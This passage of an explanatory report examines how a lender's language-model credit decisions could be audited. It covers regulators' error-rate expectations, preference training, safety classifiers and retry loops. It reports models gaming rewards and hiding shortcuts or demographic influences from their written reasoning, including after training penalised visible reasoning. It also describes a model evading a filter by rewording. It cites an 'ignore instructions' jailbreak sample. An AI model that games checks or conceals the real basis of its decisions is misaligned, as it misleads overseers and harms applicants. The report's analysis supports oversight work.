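Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint (2,064 tokens) than when it mentioned it (1,439 tokens). Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, the team trained models in six environments where a planted flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

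The hints behind these figures were so easy to use that the models had no need to write about them. The evaluation organisation METR therefore argued, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), that the figures don't mean three-quarters of all written reasoning is false. When METR made the hints harder, so that a model had to work something out to use them, the models almost always did that work in writing. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues also found fewer problems with ordinary questions, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in a consistent pattern on 13% of pairs, with a plausible argument each time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning did so on 0.04%.

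METR's point is reassuring about complicated schemes but less so about discrimination, because a model can react to the name of a school without working anything out. Karvonen and Marks tested something close to the lender's case in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had several models screen job applications that differed in signs of the candidate's race or sex. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also picked up demographic clues from candidates' colleges, and their written reasoning gave no sign of either effect.

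These models are all old now, but a more recent case from Google suggests that training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which engineers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean that the model took fewer. The share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

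The lender could make a similar mistake. Its filter blocks drafts that mention religion. If the lender later trains the model on drafts that passed, it rewards the model for leaving religion out of the text, whether or not religion still affects the decision. The filter would then block fewer drafts, and the lender might easily take that for an improvement.

### Testing the model from outside

The lender can investigate the refusal without trusting the model's own explanation. Suppose it runs the March application 200 times and gets 140 refusals. When it changes the applicant's four months in the job to two years, refusals fall to 30. When it restores the job history and changes only the school, it gets 135 refusals. This is good evidence that job history matters a lot, and it resembles the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

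The test is weaker evidence about the school. A difference of 5 refusals in 200 could easily be chance, but the samples are small enough that the school could also be raising the refusal rate by as much as 10 percentage points. The lender would need several thousand runs to rule out an effect of two or three points.

On these figures, the same application had a 30% chance of approval. Job history explains why the chance was so low, but not why this draft was a refusal rather than an approval, and more runs can't explain that either. A full explanation would have to include luck, which a court or an applicant seems unlikely to accept as a reason.

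### Letting a scorecard decide

The lender could avoid most of these difficulties by taking the decision away from the model. The model would read the documents and extract facts, such as when the applicant started work. A scorecard, a fixed table of points, would then turn the facts into a total and compare it with a pass mark. The reasons would come from the scorecard, so nobody would need to know what went on inside the model.

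The CFPB commentary describes a way to choose the principal reasons in such a system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | March applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 55 | 35 |
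| Debt payments as a share of income | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Savings | 35 | 37 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 65 | 50 | −15 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 |

The letter would cite time in current job and debt payments. For an EU applicant, the lender could add that a job history worth 60 points instead of 20 would have brought the total to 200 and reversed the decision. Both statements follow from arithmetic that anyone can check, and the same facts always lead to the same result.

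The model can still make mistakes, such as misreading a start date, but an error about a stated fact is much easier to find than an unstated influence on a verdict. An applicant who sees "time in current job" on the letter can object that they have worked there for six years, and the lender can compare the extracted date with the payslip.

This works only if the model supplies nothing but facts. If the model fills in a scorecard entry such as "employment stability: low", it is again making a judgement that nobody can explain, and the scorecard only adds up the results. The same problem arises if the model can reject applicants who pass the scorecard. Under the commentary, the reasons must come from the part of the system that the applicant failed, so the lender would have to explain the model's decision.

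The lender also loses the ability to weigh things that don't fit into a table, which is presumably why it chose a language model. An applicant might send a letter explaining that a gap in employment was due to an illness that has since passed, but a scorecard ignores that letter unless someone has already given it a row. The lender could send such cases to a loan officer, whose reasons would then have to be the factors that the officer actually reviewed. If the officer just approves what the model drafts, the lender still has to explain the model's decision.

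## Do regulators ask for certainty or for a measured error rate?

Regulators of AI systems mostly ask for a measured error rate. They expect a company to test its system, decide how much error is acceptable and monitor whether the system stays within that limit. Few demand proof that a particular decision complied with a rule. But some laws, such as the ban on religious discrimination in lending, apply to every decision, and a company that breaks one cannot defend itself by citing a low error rate.

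### The AI Act's probabilistic thresholds

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks and test it before release. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). A metric is the quantity to measure, such as the share of rule-breaking drafts that a filter misses, and a threshold is the worst value that still counts as a pass. Because the provider must define both before testing, it can't choose a pass mark to fit its results.

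The invented lender could set limits of 5% for missed violations and 1% for false alarms, and its filter would just meet them. The Act doesn't specify either limit. An examiner could object that 5% is too lax for a filter that protects a fundamental right, but that would be a dispute about how high the limit should be. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which would make little sense if the Act allowed no risk to remain.

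Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Both articles also require a system to perform consistently, and Article 15 ties that consistency to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A model that words its letters differently on each run can therefore comply if its error rate holds steady.

Article 14 assigns part of the remaining risk to people. Someone must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. It doesn't require someone to check every decision, and such checks would achieve little for the lender. The filter leaves 971,200 drafts a year, of which 1,000 break the rule. A loan officer would have to read about 970 letters to come across one violation, and might not recognise it. At three minutes a letter, reading them all would take about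 27 full-time staff.

The Act requires a check on each decision in one case, remote biometric identification. The deployer generally may not act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for credit decisions, although legislators could have written one.

### What US bank examiners now work from

For 15 years, the main US text on this subject was SR 11-7, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. It no longer applies, so it is not evidence of what examiners demand today. In it, the agencies told banks to validate their models, compare predictions with outcomes and have independent experts challenge the results. The agencies accepted that validation could never eliminate the risk of a model being wrong, and they did not ask for proof of each decision.

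The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the statistical approach. Banks compare a model's outputs with what happened, and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if errors persist beyond thresholds they set themselves. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it adds controls. The agencies acknowledge that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation.

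The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, meaning models that produce content and systems that take actions by themselves, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This divides the lender's system oddly:

- The language model that drafts the letters is outside the guidance.
- The fixed rule that strips out the religion field is outside it too.
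- A scorecard is inside if the lender derived the points statistically from past repayments.
- A filter is probably inside if it is a conventional classifier, but outside if it is itself a generative language model, as Llama Guard is.

The guidance is not binding even where it applies. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act when poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so that statement would not protect a bank that refused loans because of religion.

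*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that examiners will keep asking how banks test and monitor generative AI. It points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule despite its label. The prediction about examiners is plausible, but their questions would again be about the system, and a bank could answer them without proving anything about one customer's loan.

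The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC has since published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. The title is the agency's new term for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, and the OCC (2026) describes it as more applicable to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a problem for vendors who treat determinism as regulators'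 main concern.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the framework sets no enforceable standards. According to the law firm's summary, a bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and may adapt its validation to a model whose output can vary for the same input. The OCC thus treats this variation as something for a bank to manage. It also reminds banks that AI doesn't change their legal obligations, though it can make an outcome harder to explain and a violation harder to detect.

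Banks still have to answer regulators' questions about AI, whether or not the guidance is binding. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

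### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada has taken the opposite view of what such guidance should cover. The definition of a model in *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), includes AI. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers. During the consultation, some firms asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. In its covering letter, OSFI gave no general exemption. It left firms to rate the risk of each use and added that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm.

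A Canadian bank with the lender's system would have to rate the model's risk, have someone independent of the developers review the model, and set thresholds for what counts as a breach. It could still approve a model with known weaknesses if it had controls to compensate for them or could justify using the model anyway. Like its US counterparts, OSFI says a firm cannot eliminate model risk.

Under the guideline, a bank sets its own requirements for explainability, which may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the effect on customers, and the reviewer checks whether the model meets them. A loan refusal would presumably need a better explanation than a marketing email. But the guideline's list of information to keep, such as the model's owner, version, data sources, limitations and last review, has one entry per model and includes nothing about individual applicants. *Your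 AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes a stricter requirement than the guideline's, stating in its summary that banks and insurers must "prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions".

OSFI is stricter about vendors' models. Firms asked for a grace period to validate a vendor's update after it went live. OSFI refused, though a firm may allow limited uses before validation is complete. It also made no allowance for vendors that withhold documentation. These positions could be a serious problem for a lender whose vendor updates a model without notice. The principles in SR 26-2 also cover vendors' models, but allow for the possibility that a bank may never see the code or the data.

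### Failure rates in aircraft, factories and clinics

Safety regulators accepted numerical targets long before language models existed. Under US and European rules for large aircraft, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure began with a historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of aircraft systems, and the regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe:

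$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The 100 was an admittedly arbitrary round number. Because a calculation like this can be wrong, the rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets target failure rates for equipment such as a device that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The targets have four levels of strictness. If a device has to act no more than once a year, the lowest level allows it to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. If it has to act more often, the targets are expressed as dangerous failures per hour, and the lowest level requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours.

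The lender's filter illustrates why this distinction matters. It misses 5% of the drafts that break the rule, which would fit the lowest level if such drafts were rare. But it faces 20,000 of them a year and misses 1,000, or about one every nine hours, which is roughly 11,000 times the limit for frequent use. The lender doesn't have to meet IEC 61508, which covers physical safety, but the example shows why an accuracy percentage means little unless someone also reports how often the system has to work.

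Medical regulators accept much higher error rates. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without a doctor having to interpret them. In the trial, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients whose disease was serious enough to need a specialist (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (a specificity of 89.5%). The company had set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

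The FDA therefore authorised a device that had missed 25 of 198 patients who needed a specialist. A patient who gets a negative result can't tell from the device whether it has missed them too. The lender's filter looks better on both measures, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

### What the filter's figures lack

IDx-DR's figures come from narrow conditions. The FDA authorised it for use with one model of camera, on adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this eye disease, and the device gives no result if the photographs are too poor. The lender's model receives whatever applicants write. The lender could remove part of the difference between the two systems by replacing letters with a form and insisting on a fixed version of the model.

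Measuring these figures also requires correct answers to compare with. In the eye trial, specialists at an independent reading centre judged each patient from more detailed images than the device received. The lender can have people label the drafts that mention religion and measure how many of those its filter catches. An examiner should worry most about drafts that rely on religion without mentioning it, but the lender has no comparable way to identify them, so the 95% figure is much harder to establish for those drafts.

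Aviation's famous failure-rate target applies mainly to parts that break, so it is less helpful here than it seems. Engineers know how a valve can stick and how often it does, and can combine the rates for many such parts into a rate for the whole system. They generally don't assign failure rates to software, because software doesn't wear out. A bug is a mistake in the design, and it causes a failure whenever the software receives the input that triggers it. Aviation authorities instead require a strict development process. For the most critical flight software, developers trace the code back to written requirements and test how each condition affects each branch.

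A language model's errors are also design errors, so the failure rates of parts don't apply to it, and developers can't trace its billions of weights back to written requirements. The remaining option is to measure the whole system on realistic cases, as in the eye trial, but developers can't realistically verify a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion that way.

The consequences of an error also matter. A patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears is supposed to return for another test in 12 months, and might not have been tested at all without the device. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses gets no automatic review.

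Nothing about language models, however, prevents independent assessment. The FDA reviewed the eye trial, and IEC 61508 calls for an assessor from a separate organisation at its highest level. An outside laboratory could also test the lender's filter. The AI Act doesn't require this for credit scoring, where the provider assesses its own compliance. OSFI wants a reviewer who is independent of the developers, but the reviewer may work for the same bank.

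### Laws without a permitted error rate

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids refusing credit because of religion, and it sets no acceptable rate of such refusals. If the March applicant lost his loan because of his mosque, the lender broke the law even if its filter met every threshold in its test plan. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, such as those caused by a computer malfunction, if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid them. This covers certain mistakes, including some in notices and records, but not discrimination. It might not cover a false reason in a refusal letter either, because a lender that knew its model would get some reasons wrong would have difficulty calling those errors a malfunction.

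A lender does not have to prove in advance that each refusal is lawful. Lawfulness usually comes into question when an applicant or an agency challenges a decision, and then the record and the reasons for that decision matter far more than the filter's average error rate.

Some regulators do require a check on every item. The SEC requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block any order above a preset credit limit before it reaches the exchange. This requirement is the best support for the vendors' view, since a fixed rule is the obvious way to comply. The check works because an order and a credit limit are both numbers that software can compare exactly. Checks on every item can also be statistical. A drug manufacturer must test each batch against its specification before releasing it, but tests only a sample from the batch and applies statistical criteria.

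Laws on the most advanced AI models address individual decisions even less directly. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it does not require evidence about each output.

None of the regimes below requires a company to rerun a decision and get the same result. For aircraft, industrial equipment and medical devices, "decision" in the table means a single operation or test result.

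| Regime | Record | Replay | Statement of reasons | Guarantee of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events in the running of the system | No | On request, for some decisions | No; tests against preset thresholds |
| GDPR | No specific logging duty | No | On request, for automated decisions | No |
| US credit law | Each application | No | For each refusal, at once or on request | No, but discrimination has no permitted rate |
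| SEC rules for brokers | Each order | No | No | Limit checks on each order, for brokers with market access |
| FDA rules on drug batches | Each batch | No | No | Sample tests of each batch |
| SR 26-2 and the OCC framework | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | Nothing binding |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Each model | No | Depends on the model's use | No; thresholds that the firm sets |
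| Aircraft certification | No | No | No | No; about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure |
| IEC 61508 | No | No | No | No; failure targets at four levels |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | No | No | No | No; sensitivity and specificity in a trial |
| California's SB 53 | Critical incidents only | No | No | No |

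## How do preference training, output classifiers and retries work, and what evidence does each leave?

Most regulators would let the lender use probabilistic safeguards if it could supply the records, reasons or error rates they ask for. How much it can supply about the March refusal depends on the method. Preference training changes the model before the application arrives, a classifier checks the finished draft, and a retry replaces one draft with another.

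### How preference training works

Developers usually start from a model that they have already trained to imitate example answers. They have it write two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, they train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ on prompt $x$ is

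$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developers then adjust the original model's weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ that the new model writes. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the original model. Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new model's answers. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training on reward alone tends to produce strange texts that the reward model overrates.

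The objective also shows why preference training can't exclude an output. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 10% of the original model's drafts broke the lender's rule, and each earned a reward $1.7\beta$ lower than a compliant draft. Training would cut their share to 2%, the lender's figure. Cutting it to one in a billion would take a reward gap of about $18.5\beta$, and no finite gap would reduce it to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, so the actual share could be higher or lower.

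### What preference training leaves behind

Each comparison used in training slightly changed a huge number of weights, so the rule against relying on religion is spread through the model. An examiner can't inspect the rule as a separate component or find a record of whether the March draft followed it.

The examiner could still calculate one number. Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the quantity that it minimises for each comparison:

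$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The expression $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ takes the place of the reward. Anyone with both sets of weights could compute it for the March letter to learn how much training had raised or lowered the probability of that text. But a polite letter citing unstable income would probably score well on this measure whether or not income was the real reason.

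### Recorded derivations for training labels

Developers can document training data more fully. When a person or a judge model picks the better of two answers, developers usually keep only the choice. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) also recorded the steps that led to it. A language model fills in a form about each prompt and answer, with a topic and nine yes-or-no items, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn the form into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which answer wins. For example, if the topic is sensitive and the user asks how to do something, a refusal counts as justified and beats a substantive answer, which counts as harmful.

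Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 of their training labels from the stored forms without running the language model again. They also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same form. Anyone who disputes a label can therefore find the entry or rule that produced it.

The form is the weak point because the model can fill it in incorrectly. On 200 prompts that six people had also assessed, the model's agreement with the majority ranged from 76% for step-by-step instructions to 100% for fictional framing. It marked 43 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions when most people did not, and never missed such a request that most people had identified. It also failed to complete the form for eight prompts, all harmful and about self-harm. When another model, GLM-4.5-Air, filled in the items about the prompts, 46 of the 465 labels flipped and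 10 were lost because no rule applied.

These derivations explain the training labels, given the forms, but not the trained model's behaviour. After training on the 465 pairs, a model still refused 41% of harmless test prompts that resembled unsafe ones, down from 45%. The stored forms don't show why it refused any particular prompt. In the lender's case, a record of this kind could show that the developers had rewarded the wrong sort of letter, but not whether that caused the problem in March.

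### Scores and thresholds

A classifier at least scores every draft. Suppose the lender tests its filter at three thresholds. The middle row shows the threshold it uses, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Compliant drafts blocked | Missed violations a year | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 4% | 400 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,800 |
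| 0.7 | 85% | 0.2% | 3,000 | 1,960 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would stop 600 more violations but cause 29,400 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra violation stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what happens to a blocked draft. If a loan officer reviews it within the hour, 49 false alarms per violation may be acceptable.

Compliant drafts outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so even at a threshold of 0.5, about a third of the 28,800 blocked drafts comply with the rule. An examiner who finds "blocked" in the log therefore can't conclude that the draft broke the rule.

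The best setting can also depend on whether the classifier is checking users' requests or models' responses. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with a borderline category between safe and unsafe, under a strict and a loose reading of its labels. It used F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed violations and false alarms. For requests, the largest version scored 83.7 on the loose reading and 76.5 on the strict one. For responses, the strict reading was better, at 81.3 against 79.1.

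A log entry with the score, the threshold and the filter's version lets an examiner confirm that the lender applied the threshold it had approved. It doesn't show which rule a flagged draft may have broken, or why the filter flagged it. A score of 0.31 can be read as a 31% chance of a violation only if the lender has checked that about 31% of drafts with that score are violations. Llama Guard and some other classifiers also name a category of harm, but that label is another prediction from the same weights.

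### What a decision trace adds

SAFESHIELD, the system for which Zhou and colleagues designed the Decision Trace, combines fixed patterns with classifiers. Two sample records show how differently these methods can be audited. In one, a user tells the model to ignore its instructions and explain how to make a bomb. The trace identifies the pattern that blocked the request, so anyone can look it up and check that the request matches. In the other, a user asks for the capital of France. The rule field is empty, and the trace records only that the moderator found the question safe, that it was a general question, and that the system released the answer.

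A reader can see from the first record why the verdict was reached, because a fixed rule produced it. The second record contains only the classifiers' decisions. The record of the March refusal, which passed the filter, would look much the same.

An examiner who reads only the verdicts in a trace can also misjudge what the system did. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the system record its rejections of incoming requests but not act on them. The system then stopped 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%, although its check on incoming requests made the same decisions as before. Examiners should therefore compare the verdict with what the customer received.

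The trace's evidence field is equally important. When the researchers withheld the documents behind an answer from the final check, the check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mainly because it blocked many more answers. Someone reading a log that omitted those documents could not tell why the check had blocked them. The researchers did not test whether human auditors could use the traces.

### LEDGER's rule citations

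A classifier can also be a language model that reads a written policy and names the rule it applied. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes LEDGER, a method that writes detailed rules automatically. A small model first applies the official policy to a few hundred labelled examples. A stronger model then writes about ten extra rules to correct the small model's errors, putting exceptions before prohibitions and noting when each rule does not apply. After that, the small model answers with a one-sentence rationale, the numbers of the rules it used and a verdict.

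On 500 test posts from a hate-speech benchmark, the small model cited a rule 99.6% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 68.6%. It was still wrong about 157 posts, and it cited a rule for at least 155 of them. The rules' effect on fairness differed between benchmarks. On this one, the share of non-hateful posts mentioning protected groups that were wrongly labelled as hate speech fell from 41% to 17%. On another, it rose from 2 of 27 posts to 5 of 27.

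Badhe and Tiwari call the citations "self-reported rule attribution" because the same model outputs both the verdict and the rule cited as its basis. Editing or deleting a rule mainly changed verdicts that had cited it, which is some evidence that the citations are informative. An examiner could test a single decision by deleting the cited rule and rerunning the classifier. If the verdict changed, the rule probably mattered. If not, the rule might have played no part, or the rest of the policy might have been enough to produce the same verdict.

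LEDGER also records how often verdicts citing each rule were right, which may be more useful to an examiner than the citation itself. On the training posts, verdicts citing one exception were right 42 times out of 47, while those citing another were right only 30 times out of 63, so a log entry citing the second would be a good reason to review the decision. Only one of the ten rules met the method's standard for leaving a rule unchanged, which includes being right at least 80% of the time.

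### REALGUARD's explanations on demand

Some guards write out their reasoning before each verdict, which is slow. Liu and colleagues' guard, REALGUARD, instead passes its internal numerical states back through the model a few times before outputting its labels. Its largest version takes 57 milliseconds per check, compared with 792 for an older guard that reasons in words. A separate small model, called the audit decoder, can later write an explanation on request, using the conversation and the guard's internal states.

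A language model acting as evaluator judged 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, and human reviewers agreed with its judgements on about 95% of a sample of 386. But a decoder given only the conversation, without the guard's internal states, scored 83.8%, so most of the explanations could have been produced from the conversation alone. A decoder given only the internal states scored 59.0%, so the states do carry some information.

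The decoder's training is another reason that REALGUARD's explanations may not show how it reached its verdicts. The decoder learned to imitate shortened versions of the rationales in the training data, and nothing rewarded it for reporting what the guard had computed. Liu and colleagues accept that an explanation's usefulness "does not establish causal faithfulness", and they include an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict. If the lender used such a guard, the examiner who asked about the March draft would receive a plausible explanation generated in September.

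### The arithmetic of retries

When a filter blocks a draft and the model tries again, a violation gets another chance to slip through. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that break the rule, $s$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of compliant drafts that it blocks. The filter blocks any one attempt with probability

$$b = ps + (1-p)f$$

For the lender, this is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0288. The model makes a second attempt only if the filter blocks the first, a third only if it blocks both, and so on. The probability of releasing a violation within $r$ attempts is therefore

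$$p(1-s)\,(1 + b + \dots + b^{r-1}) = \frac{p(1-s)(1-b^r)}{1-b}$$

If the lender allows one attempt and sends blocked drafts to a loan officer who makes no mistakes, it releases 1,000 violations a year. If it retries until a draft passes, it releases about 1,030. Either way, 0.103% of the drafts that pass the filter are violations. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result in general form. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also finds that more retries don't improve the reliability of what a checker accepts.

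By accepting those 30 violations, the lender avoids having a loan officer look at 28,800 blocked drafts, which at three minutes each would take less than one full-time job.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied retries on programming tasks, where a model wrote code until it passed the tests. When they penalized wrong code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero. The models they used are now old, but retries are limited because the tests can pass wrong code, and this applies to newer models too. The limit disappears only when the checker never passes a wrong answer, as with a program that checks mathematical proofs.

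Adding a different check can help much more than adding attempts. Suppose each draft had to pass two filters that both had the lender's error rates and made their mistakes independently. Retrying until a draft passed both would release about 52 violations a year, according to the formula of Zhao and colleagues. Running the same filter twice would not help, because it would give the same draft the same score. Two real filters would probably perform somewhere between these two cases, since both are likely to miss the subtlest violations.

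### When one application keeps producing violations

The figure of 1,030 assumes that attempts are independent and that each has a 2% chance of a violation whoever the applicant is, which probably doesn't hold. If the name of a school triggers a violation, it may do so in every draft for that applicant. Then every draft is a violation ($p = 1$) and the classifier blocks each one with probability $b = 0.95$, so four attempts release a violation with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. Ten attempts would release one 40% of the time, and retrying until something passes would make it certain.

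Zhao and colleagues found this kind of unevenness when they gave GPT-6 Astra long chains of arithmetic. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong on average, but the error rate varied too sharply along the chains for a single rate to describe the results.

Suppose the lender's 2% all comes from 20,000 applications on which every draft breaks the rule. The averages for the model and the filter are unchanged, but the lender would now release 3,710 violations a year if it allowed four attempts, and all 20,000 if it allowed unlimited attempts. The filter's errors could also depend on the application. If it caught every draft on 19,000 of these applications and missed every draft on the other 1,000, the lender would release 1,000 violations however often it retried. The lender can't tell which of these cases it is in from the filter's average error rates, so it has to test the whole loop.

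Retries also stop being independent when the model learns why its draft was blocked. *Prompt2Craft* (2025), which has language models plan how to assemble craft objects, describes both common ways to retry: sending the model the reason for the failure or repeating the original request. Feedback may lead the model to correct a real mistake, but *ReAPO* (2026) points out that telling a model its answer to a true-or-false question was wrong narrows the options without improving its reasoning.

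If a lender's model gets feedback that the filter blocked a draft for the word "mosque", it can drop the word and still refuse the application. If every draft for that application is a violation and the filter catches only half of the disguised ones, four attempts (the blocked draft and three disguised retries) would release a violation 88% of the time.

### The number of attempts as evidence

A retry loop leaves one useful piece of evidence, the number of attempts a draft needed. How much that number reveals depends on whether violations are spread evenly across applications. The table gives the chance that a released draft is a violation, first if every draft has the same 2% risk, and then if 2% of applications always produce violations and the rest never do.

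| Passed on attempt | Same risk for every draft | Risk concentrated in 2% of applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the second case, a draft that passes on the third attempt is almost certainly a violation, because the filter rarely blocks a compliant application twice.

Real tasks probably lie between the two columns. Rao and colleagues grouped maths problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic check, then had people examine the answers that passed. The reviewers found that 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Harder problems need more attempts, and an answer that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be a wrong one that the check missed.

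The lender should therefore log the number of attempts and have someone review the letters that needed several. If the risk were concentrated as in the table, about 1,860 drafts a year would pass on the third or fourth attempt, and about 1,760 of them would be violations. A loan officer who can recognise a violation would find far more of them in these letters than in ordinary ones, where the officer would have to read about 970 to find one. A language model might not be a good substitute for the officer. People found that 49% of the maths answers that had needed five to eight attempts were wrong, but two model judges flagged only 24% and 13%.

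## How often do these methods fail, and in what ways?

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of how often a safety filter fails. It paid people to attack its filters and counted how often the filters refused ordinary requests. Those tests concern deliberate misuse, so a filter that does well in them may not stop a chatbot from giving a customer the wrong refund policy.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

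Anthropic uses classifiers to guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples for the classifiers from it (Sharma, Tong et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). One classifier reads the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

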